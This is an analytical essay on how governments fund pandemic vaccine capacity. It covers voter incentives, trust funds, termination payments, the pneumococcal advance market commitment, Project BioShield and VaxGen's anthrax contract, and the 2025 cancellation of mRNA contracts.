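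From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, even though preparedness was a much better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 over the long run. These are averages for projects the government chose to fund, so additional projects might prevent less.

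Impatience does not seem to be the whole explanation. Voters did not reward preparedness even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. Relief won votes when it was paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not when it was a shared benefit, such as clearing debris. A contract that keeps a vaccine factory ready is also a shared benefit, and in most years people see no benefit from it. The study covered storms, floods and similar events, so applying its findings to pandemics is an extrapolation.

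More recent surveys suggest that voters favor prevention more than these results imply. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed about 2,900 American adults in 2021 and 2,100 in 2023. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and only 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention kept most of its lead after respondents read opposing arguments. Even most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government thought the government should have spent more on preparing for a pandemic like COVID-19. Actual votes also suggest support, since ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

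Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not hear about prevention, while relief follows disasters that get heavy news coverage. Politicians may also misread the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think people care more about relief than preparedness. But *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) found that mayors gained no votes from prevention plans, even when the plans clearly reduced the cost of disasters to their towns.

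These findings are compatible, because people can favour prevention when a survey asks them to choose and still not think about it when they vote. For a supplier, the problem is the same either way, because a politician who quietly cuts a reserve is unlikely to lose an election over it. The remedy depends more on which explanation is right. If voters care about the reserve but don't know when it is cut, publishing regular audits could make cuts politically riskier. If they don't care much, the commitment has to hold without pressure from voters.

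Tabarrok takes the second view in *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025). He blames the poor response to COVID-19 on ordinary political incentives (short-sighted voters, gridlocked bureaucracies and officials' fear of blame) and expects the same incentives to operate next time, so he doesn't rely on better leaders or a reorganised government. The US already tried reorganisation after September 11, 2001, when it created the Department of Homeland Security to bring scattered agencies together.

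He prefers measures that need little continued attention from politicians, and temporary public–private bodies such as Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that developed COVID-19 vaccines. Such bodies can avoid slow procurement rules. But a body set up after an outbreak begins cannot sign contracts in advance, so it depends on money and factory capacity that others have already arranged.

Organised interests make the imbalance worse. Tabarrok notes that US airlines, which had spent more than $100 million on lobbying the year before the pandemic, secured about $60 billion to pay staff they did not need. Operation Warp Speed was new and had no established supporters in Congress. Lobbying can also affect which products a government commits to buy. Kremer and colleagues point out that firms with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby than firms with an early idea, and that politicians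 prefer projects that succeed while they are still in office. They suggest launching several commitments together, so that quick successes help maintain support for the long-term ones.

### Ways to bind the buyer

Tabarrok's main proposal for protecting the money is a Pandemic Trust Fund. The US government would set aside $250 billion of its own bonds and earmark the interest for pandemic preparation. At an interest rate of 3%, the bonds would provide $7.5 billion a year without annual budget negotiations. The fund would also give officials legal authority to spend quickly in an emergency.

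Tabarrok admits that the fund would be something of an "accounting fiction", because the government would owe the money to itself, but he argues that such fictions can still change what politicians do. For example, when the trust fund for Social Security, the US public pension system, ran short in the 1970s and early 1980s, the government set up a commission that repaired the fund's finances.

The comparison with Social Security makes the pandemic fund look safer than it would be. Social Security sends money directly to millions of voters, the kind of spending Healy and Malhotra found voters reward. A fund for idle factories would have few defenders, and Congress could pass a law to redirect it. Manufacturers would still see it as money the government could spend on something else, at least until the government had pledged it in a contract.

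Multi-year appropriations have a similar weakness. The legislature approves several years of funding in one vote, which removes the yearly temptation to cut. But a later legislature can usually take back money that officials have not yet committed by contract, so the protection is much stronger if they sign contracts early.

Tabarrok's earlier paper goes further and recommends paying the supplier at the start. It describes contracts in which the US Department of Defense helped pay for a vaccine plant and in return received options to use the plant in an emergency. A firm might commit to keeping the capacity for 25 years. Later politicians would save little by cancelling, because the government has already paid most of the cost.

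The danger now is that the supplier will neglect its side of the deal. Tabarrok thinks these contracts are partly self-enforcing, because the supplier can use the plant to make its own products and so has a reason to keep it running. He concedes that this works less well if the government wants more capacity than the supplier needs. One solution he offers is for the supplier to maintain two production lines, which would make it cheaper to switch between products in normal times and let the government use both lines at once in an emergency.

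An escrow account protects a supplier better than a trust fund or an appropriation because the government no longer controls the money, but it is also the least flexible choice. If a government puts $300 million in escrow for vaccines against one family of viruses and AI then makes a different threat more likely, the government cannot redirect the money. It could describe the eligible products more broadly, but the terms might then be vague, and Kremer and colleagues warn that a buyer with too much freedom to interpret the standard can use that freedom to hold up the firm, for example by threatening to rule that a finished vaccine does not qualify.

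A termination payment lets the government cancel a contract if it compensates the firm. Suppose a firm spends $200 million on a production line, and the government agrees to pay $50 million a year for five years. Of each payment, $40 million repays the construction cost and $10 million covers running costs. If the government could cancel freely after two years, it would save $150 million and the firm would lose the $120 million it had not yet recovered. If the contract required the government to pay that $120 million on cancellation, the government would save only the $30 million in running costs.

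If the government must make a large payment to cancel a contract, cancelling saves too little to tempt a finance ministry looking for cuts, but the government can still leave if the production line becomes useless. Suppliers have good reason to ask for such terms, because the US government cancelled several vaccine contracts in 2025. The payment reassures a supplier only if the government has already set the money aside, and it doesn't guarantee that the factory will be there when an outbreak comes.

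All of these arrangements involve a trade-off between reassuring suppliers and adapting to new threats. For an engineered pandemic, the most promising compromise is to fix what the supplier will be paid but leave open what it will make. A capacity contract with a funded termination payment can do this if the production line can switch between vaccines. Escrow makes more sense for a product whose usefulness is unlikely to change.

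### Where pandemics do not fit the model

The vaccines in the model have steady demand because new children are born every year, so firms use all the capacity they build. Several of the results depend on capacity being fully used. But extra capacity for pandemic supplies has no customers in most years.

A payment that depends on sales is much less attractive to a firm when those sales depend on a pandemic that may not happen. Suppose the chance of a severe pandemic is 3% a year, roughly in line with the historical record. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is about 26%. A $300 million fund that pays only if a pandemic creates demand is worth about $79 million to the firm on average, before allowing for the wait. A firm would not build a $100 million factory for that return. The government would need to offer a much larger reward or, more simply, pay for the capacity whether or not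 anyone needs the doses.

A very large reward would bring back the hold-up problem during a pandemic, when a government would face public anger over the price and could use emergency powers against the firm. But the firm would also have unusual power over a government desperate for doses. The model gives each side a fixed share of the gains, so it can't show which effect would be stronger. It also doesn't account for a dose being worth far more in the third month of an outbreak than in the twelfth. A pandemic contract should therefore specify delivery dates as well as quantities.

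*Vaccine Procurement Contracts for Developing Countries* (Martin, Gupta and Natarajan, 2020) adds uncertain demand and assumes the funder has a fixed budget. It compares the usual per-dose subsidy with two alternatives and finds that the best choice depends on the size of the budget. A buyer therefore needs to decide how much to spend before it can choose the best type of contract.

The theory is least helpful for masks, gowns and gloves, which many small manufacturers produce. Kremer and colleagues extend their model to several competing firms. Without an AMC, these firms together build more capacity than a monopolist would, although adding more firms can sometimes reduce the total. But the model assumes that the firms are identical and all bargain with a single donor. Mask factories differ in size and cost, and they sell to thousands of hospitals and distributors, few of which could force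 the price down on their own.

In the model, an AMC is not worth the donor's money if capacity is cheap to build, because the firm has little to lose from hold-up. Simple protective equipment may be close to this case. Its makers have a different problem. In ordinary years hospitals buy from the cheapest supplier, so a factory that opened during an emergency can lose all its customers afterwards even if no buyer breaks a promise.

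A government could still pay such factories to stay ready, perhaps by auctioning shares of a total supply target. It would then have to inspect dozens of plants instead of one or two, and some firms might go out of business before the next emergency. For goods that store well, vendor-managed inventory may be easier.

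## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment compared with other vaccines

The first advance market commitment (AMC) paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. It remains the best real-world evidence on whether a pledged fund persuades firms to build capacity. In 2007 the WHO estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. A vaccine for infants had been available in rich countries since 2000, but it didn't cover several strains common in Africa and Asia. Vaccines covering those strains were already in late-stage trials, so the donors' main problem was getting firms to make enough for poor countries.

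### The terms

Italy, the UK, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the pneumococcal vaccine commitment in 2007. Gavi launched it in 2009 for 73 countries. Its designers expected those countries to need 200 million doses a year. As Kremer and colleagues describe, a firm that committed to supply X million doses a year for ten years received X/200 of the fund. In return, the firm could charge no more than $3.50 a dose.

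In the first tender, in March 2010, GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, so each earned 30/200 of the fund, or $225 million. Gavi paid this as a top-up, so a firm received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of its 300 million doses and $3.50 for the rest. The subsidy averaged 75 cents a dose over the whole contract.

The donors' pledges were legally binding, but the subsidy was payable only on doses that countries ordered. Most of the money for the $3.50 base price had to come from Gavi's general budget, which depended on future fundraising. UNICEF, the buyer, guaranteed to purchase only 20%, 15% and 10% of the yearly commitment in the first three years of each contract. *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation of the design by the consultancy Dalberg, puts the guaranteed part at 6% of the contracts' value. GSK and Pfizer told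 Dalberg that this was too small to affect their decisions.

Four more rounds of contracts followed, according to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*.

| Signed | Yearly commitment | Base price per dose at signing | Share of fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK 30 million, Pfizer 30 million | $3.50 | 30% |
| 2011 | GSK 18 million, Pfizer 18 million | $3.50 | 18% |
| 2013 | GSK 24 million, Pfizer 26 million | $3.40 | 25% |
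| 2018 | Pfizer 19 million | $2.95 | 9.5% |
| 2020 | Serum Institute of India 10 million | $2.00 | 5% |

In each of the first four rounds, UNICEF ordered less than Gavi's demand forecast, to leave room for new manufacturers. Only the Serum Institute entered, in 2020. Donors then agreed to split the remaining money, roughly $200 million, between the COVAX AMC and Gavi's ordinary pneumococcal programme.

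### The comparison with rotavirus vaccine

Supply to the 73 countries grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million a year from 2016. Some of that growth would probably have happened without the AMC, so Kremer and colleagues gauged its effect by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Gavi bought rotavirus vaccine over a similar period without an AMC.

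The economists chose the comparison vaccine by elimination from six vaccination programmes under way at the time. Three of the others used older vaccines, and many rich countries did not use the yellow fever vaccine. The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) goes to older children, which alone could explain a slow rollout.

For each vaccine, the comparison divides the share of children in the 73 countries who had received the final dose on schedule by the share worldwide. A ratio of 1 means that children in these countries were as likely to be fully vaccinated as children worldwide. The ratio accounts for one vaccine being more popular than the other everywhere. Counting from the year each vaccine was introduced globally, coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the other.

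The economists then converted the gap between the two ratios into children:

*extra children immunised in a year = (pneumococcal ratio − rotavirus ratio) × global pneumococcal coverage × infants in Gavi countries*

Suppose that in one year the ratios were 0.8 and 0.4, global pneumococcal coverage was 40%, and Gavi countries had 75 million infants. The extra number immunised would be (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.4 × 75 million, or 12 million. The same calculation with the real figures, summed over the second to tenth years, gives 67 million children. The economists estimate that immunising them saved more than 12 million years of healthy life.

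The economists don't present this as proof of what the AMC achieved, because "we lack a valid counterfactual". Nobody knows when firms would have finished the vaccines without the AMC, how much donors would have spent on research directly, or what price Gavi would have paid. They argue that the AMC was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up adoption, because the vaccine saved a year of healthy life for about $83 at the initial prices. That is a good argument for buying the vaccine but a weaker one for buying it through an AMC, because an ordinary purchase agreement of the same size might have worked as well.

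Kremer and colleagues treat the worse shortages of rotavirus vaccine as a sign that firms expanded faster when they had an AMC. But in interviews for the final evaluation of the pilot, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), people recalled countries asking for both vaccines and introducing the pneumococcal one because no rotavirus vaccine was available. The shortage therefore lowered rotavirus coverage and probably raised pneumococcal coverage, so the 67 million figure may overstate the AMC's own effect.

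The pneumococcal vaccine had other advantages. Gavi had decided to offer it in 2006, before donors had committed money to the AMC, and the WHO recommended it in 2007. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), a mid-term evaluation, adds that earlier campaigns had built political support for the vaccine. By March 2015, Gavi had provided about $1.18 billion for it on top of $851 million from the AMC. The consultants concluded that the AMC had clearly helped, but that the results could not be credited to it alone.

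### Supply, shortages and research

For its 2021 evaluation for Gavi, Dalberg interviewed 71 experts and compared the rollout of the pneumococcal vaccine with those of the vaccines against rotavirus, HPV and Hib, another bacterium that causes meningitis. More than half of the 73 countries introduced the pneumococcal vaccine within four years, compared with seven years for the Hib vaccine and eight for the rotavirus vaccine. Dalberg concluded that the AMC had probably sped up adoption, although not in the way its designers expected.

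Most national decision-makers adopted the vaccine because the disease killed many children, Gavi encouraged them to, and doses were available. They had never heard of the AMC, whose designers had assumed that its promise of stable prices and long-term supply would lead governments to adopt the vaccine. If the AMC sped up adoption, it probably did so mainly by increasing the number of doses.

GSK told the evaluators that it had invested $400 million in capacity, and Pfizer reported investing more than $100 million. Both had planned some of this investment before the AMC was launched. GSK appears to have started planning a large plant in Singapore, aimed at low-income markets, before discussions of the AMC began. But Boston Consulting Group found that each firm expanded further because of the AMC and its contracts. The AMC most likely enlarged an expansion that was already under way.

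Even so, there was not enough vaccine in the early years. Almost every country that wanted to introduce it in 2012 or 2013 had to wait, partly because of shortages, and Bangladesh and Nigeria waited more than a year. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, counts 23 delayed introductions and estimates that 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine as a result.

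One cause of the shortage was UNICEF's decision to reserve some orders for new manufacturers. According to Boston Consulting Group, this led GSK and Pfizer to expand less aggressively than they might have. The competitor expected to fill the reserved orders was years away from having a product, so children went without vaccine in the meantime. A production problem at GSK also cut the 2013 supply by 14 million doses.

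MSF also blames demand forecasts that were too low, whereas Gavi's evaluators found them consistently too high. Their main evidence is that planned doses exceeded shipments in every year from 2010 to 2020 except 2011. This proves little about the shortage years, because firms could not ship doses they had not made. It is more convincing for 2015 to 2019, when there were no major supply delays but countries still bought less than Gavi had forecast. GSK and Pfizer had to store unsold vaccine at their own expense, and both came to rely on their own forecasts instead of Gavi's. This is a serious flaw because the scheme was meant to give manufacturers confidence in future demand.

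The AMC did not noticeably speed up research. All five manufacturers that the evaluators interviewed said so, and Boston Consulting Group reached a similar conclusion in 2015. The Serum Institute's vaccine arrived five years later than planned, after eight or nine years of clinical trials. When the company signed its contract, Gavi (2020) announced that the AMC had "now achieved everything it set out to do", although faster vaccine development had been one of the AMC's formal objectives.

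The advance market commitment (AMC) led firms to adapt vaccines they already had. GSK and Pfizer both developed four-dose vials, which are cheaper and take up less refrigerated space per dose than single-dose vials. One of the companies told the evaluators it didn't think it would have done this without the AMC.

### The dispute over price

Gavi reports that almost everyone the evaluators consulted considered the pilot a success. But MSF calculates that 82% of the $1.5 billion went to Pfizer and GSK, two multinationals that already sold the vaccine in rich countries, and argues that the money increased their profits more than necessary. The companies did not have to disclose their costs or share their technology with manufacturers in poorer countries. The Serum Institute's executive director said he had predicted years earlier that most of the money would go to big companies, with "maybe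 a few crumbs left for us".

Price competition was weak. GSK and Pfizer both bid the maximum of $3.50 in the first two rounds, and by 2020 they had reduced their prices only to $3.05 and $2.90. They had little reason to go lower, because each firm's share of the subsidy fund depended on how many doses it committed to supply, and a lower price did not increase it.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the right benchmark is a firm's reservation price, the lowest price at which it will take part, rather than its production cost. The reservation price may be well above the cost of making a dose, because the subsidy may not cover all the new capacity and because richer countries may demand discounts once they see what poor countries pay.

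The economists also calculated when a donor should have offered $2 instead of $3.50, given that a firm might refuse the lower price. The answer depends on how much health the savings could buy elsewhere. If another health programme could save a year of healthy life for $1,638, the average yearly income in Gavi countries, the lower offer made sense only if the risk of refusal was below 1.5%. If another programme could save a year for $150, the donor could accept a risk of about 25%.

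The risk of refusal was probably substantial for at least one firm. Dalberg simulated the decision using what the designers knew at the time and found that a high-cost manufacturer had only a 60% chance of accepting even $3.50. But in most of its scenarios, the firms earned at least the 10–20% return they would have required. A low-cost manufacturer could have earned that much without any subsidy by selling 750 million doses at $3.50, if there was enough demand.

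The donors wanted two suppliers and set one price ceiling for both, so they had to offer enough for the more expensive one. MSF is probably right, then, that they overpaid at least one firm. Kremer and colleagues accept that at least one would likely have taken less, since both stayed in the scheme as prices fell. Requiring firms to disclose their costs, as MSF proposes, would have helped the donors estimate the lowest price each firm would accept. But they would still have had to guess, because that price also depends on how much a firm worries about losing money in richer markets.

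### Relevance to an engineered pandemic

The pilot is reasonable evidence that governments can use advance contracts to increase capacity for a product that is nearly ready and has steady demand. GSK and Pfizer could invest with only 6% of the contracts' value guaranteed because new babies need the vaccine every year. If a country delayed introducing the vaccine, UNICEF moved the unsold doses to a later year of the contract. A factory built only for pandemic vaccines has no steady demand, so a 6% guarantee would give its owner very little assured revenue.

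A bigger guarantee can lower the price. In 2013 Pfizer agreed to cut its price from $3.50 to $3.40 that year and $3.30 from 2014, and to apply the cut to doses left on its earlier contracts. In exchange, Gavi guaranteed payment of the base price for 80% of the doses contracted for 2013 to 2015. This was a single negotiation, but it fits the theory that firms charge less when the buyer takes on more of the risk.

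The pilot provides little evidence on surge supply, but that evidence should worry a government that plans to sign contracts after an outbreak begins. GSK's commitment to supply 30 million doses a year started 22 months after it signed its first contract, and Pfizer's started a year after that, even though both companies already had finished or nearly finished vaccines and had planned some of the expansion. Meeting the US goal of making a pandemic vaccine widely available within 130 days would require factories that already exist.

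Governments would also have to decide how much they value competition. The pneumococcal commitment held back part of the market for later suppliers, which contributed to early shortages, and the third supplier still took ten years to arrive. Early doses would be worth far more in a pandemic, so governments would do better to contract at the start for all the capacity they need. GSK's production trouble in 2013 is a reason to divide that capacity between at least two firms, even if a single firm would be cheaper.

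The pilot did not fairly test whether an AMC can bring about new inventions, because its donors chose a disease for which vaccines were almost finished. The Serum Institute's vaccine comes closest to a fair test. The company had a direct research grant from the Gates Foundation as well as the prospect of AMC money, and its vaccine was still five years late. A government that wants vaccines against pathogens nobody has seen yet would have to pay for much of the research itself, since the pilot provides no evidence that a promise to buy would be enough.

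## The US government as the only buyer of biodefence drugs and vaccines

Unlike the pneumococcal vaccine, which has millions of new patients every year, a vaccine against anthrax or smallpox has almost none, so a firm that develops one depends on governments wanting to stockpile it. Since 2004 the US has bought such products through Project BioShield, under which it promises to buy drugs and vaccines that companies are still developing. The project is the longest test so far of using advance purchases to defend against a deliberate attack.

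### A ten-year fund

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the US, five of whom died. Drug companies told Congress they had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on treatments for attacks that might never come. Congress responded by setting aside $5.593 billion in a single vote for purchases from fiscal year 2004 to 2013.

The Project BioShield Act of 2004 let the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agree the quantity and price of a drug or vaccine up to eight years before it expected delivery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* (2012). The product did not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, as long as the evidence suggested it would eventually qualify. But the firm received no money until it had delivered a substantial part of the order.

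Developers said that a multi-year fund reserved for purchases was essential to their participation. They stood to gain from such a fund, but firms did sign up. By 2014 HHS had awarded contracts for 12 products, according to an update of the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. The largest drug companies mostly stayed away, and GSK became a supplier only by buying a smaller firm that already had a contract.

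Congress also took back or redirected $2.291 billion of the fund over the ten years, about 41% of it. Nearly all of this stayed in biodefence or pandemic preparation, and $1.825 billion paid for the later stages of developing new products, but a firm hoping to sell a finished vaccine could no longer count on that money to buy it. HHS had made the fund easier to cut by spending slowly. It committed an average of $290 million a year through 2012, while Congress had expected $560 million. Congress took money that HHS had not yet committed, which supports the theoretical argument for signing contracts early.

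### VaxGen's anthrax vaccine

The first BioShield contract was also the largest, and it failed. In November 2004 HHS agreed to pay VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The existing vaccine took six doses over 18 months, and officials wanted one that needed no more than three. VaxGen had two years to deliver the first 25 million doses.

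The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated what went wrong. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) reports that federal officials had put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, while VaxGen put it at 10% to 15%. Industry experts thought a vaccine at that stage would normally need another five to eight years and have a 30% chance of success. VaxGen had not yet shown that its vaccine would stay stable in storage, and a federal research institute was still paying the company to test this.

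Given VaxGen's own estimate of its chances, the contract's expected value was about $90 million to $130 million before any costs. The company told GAO that it had counted on officials being flexible about the deadline, and in 2006 they gave it two more years. They could do little to help with money, because the law tied payment to delivery. VaxGen never had more than 120 staff and had to pay for any extra development work itself.

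The standard also changed after VaxGen signed. Seven months into the contract, the FDA published draft guidance on using unapproved products in an emergency. The research institute had assumed that a BioShield product needed to be about 30% of the way to a licence, but the guidance seemed to call for 85% to 90%. HHS had also bought 10 million doses of the old vaccine as a stopgap, and the FDA told VaxGen that doctors would use its vaccine only after those ran out.

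In November 2006 the FDA stopped VaxGen from starting its next trial because of doubts about the vaccine's stability. HHS cancelled the contract the following month. VaxGen had spent $175 million developing the vaccine, according to Fierce Biotech's *U.S. cancels VaxGen's $877M vaccine contract*. The government lost only about $1.5 million, which it had paid for security upgrades, and could spend the rest of the contract money on other products.

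The government paid for no vaccine because VaxGen delivered none, which is how a forcing contract should work financially. But the government had spent two years relying on a supplier that expected to fail. Paying only on delivery does not keep out firms that are unlikely to succeed, because a small company with few other prospects may accept terms that a larger one would refuse. This kind of contract is better suited to a nearly finished product from a firm that can afford setbacks.

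Congress had already drawn a similar conclusion. On the day of the cancellation, President Bush signed a law to revive the programme, as CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reported. The law allowed HHS to pay up to half of a contract's value before delivery, as the firm reached agreed milestones. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays firms directly to develop products that are not ready for a purchase contract. Most of the money that Congress later took from the BioShield fund went to BARDA.

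### What the programme bought

The Congressional Research Service gives figures for what HHS committed from the ten-year fund, excluding the cancelled VaxGen order.

| Threat | Amount committed, 2004–2013 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | $1,454 million | 44% |
| Smallpox | $1,085 million | 33% |
| Botulinum toxin | $476 million | 14% |
| Radiation and nerve agents | about $294 million | 9% |

At the end of 2012 HHS had contracts for nine products besides VaxGen's. Five had FDA approval, and the FDA approved the other four between 2013 and 2019. That is a far better record than for drug development in general, partly because HHS chose some established products and BARDA could support others until they were ready for a purchase contract.

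Anthrax and smallpox continued to dominate purchases after the ten-year fund ended. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) found that nearly three-quarters of the $4.8 billion HHS committed to stockpile purchases between 2015 and 2021, from BioShield and other regular funds, went to these two threats. Protective equipment, including masks, received about $6 million, or 0.1%.

Officials told GAO that anthrax and smallpox had been priorities for years and that several products for them were available to buy. HHS also has to keep replacing the products it has already bought as they expire. One anthrax vaccine lasts four years and one smallpox pill lasts seven.

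Another reason was to keep factories open. A 2016 federal review listed five products that HHS should buy partly to keep their production lines active. The four for anthrax or smallpox all came from one manufacturer, which received $1.7 billion for them over the seven years. HHS was in effect paying for production capacity by ordering stock. HHS is the firm's main customer for these products but has no other supplier, so either side can face the hold-up problem.

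The best evidence for the programme is a smallpox vaccine from Bavarian Nordic, a Danish company. HHS wanted it for people whose medical conditions made the older smallpox vaccine unsafe. It signed a contract in 2007, 12 years before the FDA approved the vaccine, and had committed $652 million for 24 million doses by 2014. Because of the advance contract, the US had a supplier and an approved vaccine to use against mpox, a related disease, when it spread in 2022. But the government had failed to maintain the stock. The New York Times reported that summer that about 20 million older doses had expired, leaving only about 2,400 ready for use when the outbreak began.

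Mpox was a favourable case because the virus is a close relative of smallpox. BioShield is poorly suited to a pathogen nobody has seen, because HHS can use BioShield contracts only against threats that the Department of Homeland Security has formally assessed as dangerous enough to affect national security. Officials can add a new threat only once they have something to assess. In its first decade, the programme also spent more on anthrax than on any other threat, and anthrax is not a pandemic risk because it does not spread from person to person.

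The budget has barely adjusted. ASPR, the HHS agency that runs both BARDA and the national stockpile, planned to spend $850 million on BioShield in fiscal year 2026 and $1 billion on the stockpile. Its programme for "Disease X", the usual name for an unknown future pathogen, received only $10 million. Some of BARDA's other work could also help against a new pathogen, so that figure understates total spending on the threat.

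### Yearly budgets since 2014

When the ten-year fund ran out, Congress did not replace it. A 2013 law allowed up to $2.8 billion over the next five years, or $560 million a year, but Congress provided only $255 million for the first year. That money did not expire if HHS left it unspent, which helps because several products may be ready for a contract in one year and none in the next. But a firm starting a ten-year development project could no longer count on the money to buy its product having already been set aside.

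Congress has since increased yearly funding to $825 million for fiscal year 2025 and $850 million for 2026, more than the original fund's yearly average before adjusting for inflation. Federal planners had estimated that BioShield needed much more, $1.63 billion, according to *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025) from the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition that lobbies for this spending.

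The White House wants to cut BARDA's budget from $1.05 billion in 2026 to $654 million in 2027, and has requested $725 million for BioShield, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*. But ASPR's multi-year plan, published in July 2026, estimates that BARDA needs $13.7 billion in 2027, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. That is about ten times the White House request for BARDA and BioShield combined. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) states that its figures represent assessed need and do not replace the President's request, so a supplier can't treat them as a forecast of orders.

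By early December 2026, Congress had still not settled the department's budget for the fiscal year that began in October and was relying on a stopgap law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (Public Law 119-103; U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026).

The legal framework is also unsettled. Many provisions of the main preparedness law expired in September 2023, and as of August 2025, Congress had extended several of them only until that September (Congressional Research Service, 2025). U.S. Representative Lori Trahan (2026) announced the latest attempt at new legislation, a House bill called the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act, on November 24. BioShield has received money throughout, but firms have to plan around temporary extensions as well as yearly budgets.

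### The cancelled mRNA contracts

In 2025 HHS cancelled mRNA vaccine contracts because it had changed its mind about the technology. These vaccines give the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, which trains the immune system to recognise the virus. Manufacturers can redesign them quickly, which made them an obvious choice for pandemic preparation.

HHS awarded Moderna $176 million in July 2024 to develop an mRNA vaccine against pandemic influenza, and another $590 million in January 2025, just before the change of administration. In May 2025 it terminated the award for late-stage development and gave up its right to buy the vaccine. An HHS spokesman said mRNA technology was under-tested and further investment was not scientifically or ethically justifiable. On the same day, Moderna published early results from about 300 adults, 98% of whom had reached an antibody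 level that researchers associate with protection.

In August HHS announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It ended some contracts, removed the mRNA work from others and rejected new proposals, but let a few late-stage projects finish. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that these vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate.

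Many scientists replied that mRNA vaccines had prevented a great many deaths from COVID-19, even though protection against infection faded, and that mutation weakens other kinds of vaccine too. Michael Osterholm, an infectious-disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he had not seen a more dangerous public health decision in 50 years, and pointed to how quickly mRNA vaccines can be produced. The loss of speed is the most serious objection for an engineered pandemic, because a slower technology would make the US goal of a widely available vaccine within 130 days even harder to reach.

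Moderna looked for other funders. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that finances vaccine development, offered up to $54.3 million for a late-stage trial of the influenza vaccine. This allowed the project to continue, with less than a tenth of the January 2025 award. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials because it could not earn a return without access to the US market. He was responding to official hostility to vaccines in general, so the cancelled contracts explain only part of that decision.

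These were mostly development awards, not BioShield purchase contracts, so they don't prove that HHS would abandon an order for a finished product. But a firm deciding whether to develop a vaccine has to consider both stages. VaxGen lost its contract after missing a milestone, a risk it could at least estimate. The risk that a future administration will reject a whole technology is much harder to estimate.

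### The price of being able to cancel

US government contracts normally include a clause that lets the government cancel for its own convenience. It then pays the firm's allowable costs for work already done, but not the profit the firm expected to make. A firm that thinks cancellation is possible will ask for a higher price:

*price needed = (return required − chance of cancellation × compensation) ÷ (1 − chance of cancellation)*

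Suppose a firm must invest $100 million and needs $120 million back on average to make the project worthwhile. If the government cannot cancel, a price of $120 million is enough. With a 25% chance of cancellation and no compensation, the firm needs a price of $160 million. If the government refunds the full $100 million when it cancels, the required price falls to about $127 million.

The refund removes most of the premium in this example, but it covers only costs that the firm can charge to the contract. A company that spends its own money on a production line because it expects later orders may get none of that money back. Firms with profitable alternatives can leave, and the government then has to rely on companies with fewer options, such as VaxGen.

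A funded termination payment would protect a firm's own investment, but the government still needs to be able to end the contract when a product fails. The contract could therefore require the payment only when the government changes its policy, not when the firm misses a clear technical milestone.

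## Vaccine orders and reserved vaccine factories since 2009

A government preparing for a pandemic can pay for a place in a vaccine maker's queue, for doses, or for a factory kept ready to make vaccine. Two pandemics have tested some of these contracts. Most of those tested produced vaccine, but later than it would be needed against a fast-spreading engineered pathogen.

| Contract | What the buyer expected | What it paid for | What arrived |
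|---|---|---|---|
| UK influenza contracts, 2007 | 30 million to 132 million doses once the WHO declared a pandemic | Priority, then doses | First injections 132 days after the declaration, and later a surplus |
| US COVID-19 orders, 2020–21 | 700 million doses from three suppliers | Doses and, for some firms, research and production lines | 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021 |
| COVAX, 2020–21 | 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 | Doses, as cash came in | The billionth dose in January 2022 |
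| Emergent's Baltimore plant, 2012–21 | Factory space for pandemic vaccines | Construction and reserved capacity | Some usable vaccine, after contamination and a three-month shutdown |
| EU FAB, 2023 onwards | Up to 325 million doses a year | Readiness | No pandemic has tested it |

### Dormant influenza contracts

Under a "sleeping contract" for influenza vaccine, a manufacturer reserves part of its future output for a government, usually for a yearly fee. This suits influenza because factories already make a new flu vaccine every year. In 2004 European regulators also began letting firms seek approval for a "mock-up" vaccine made with a stand-in strain, which left less to approve in an emergency.

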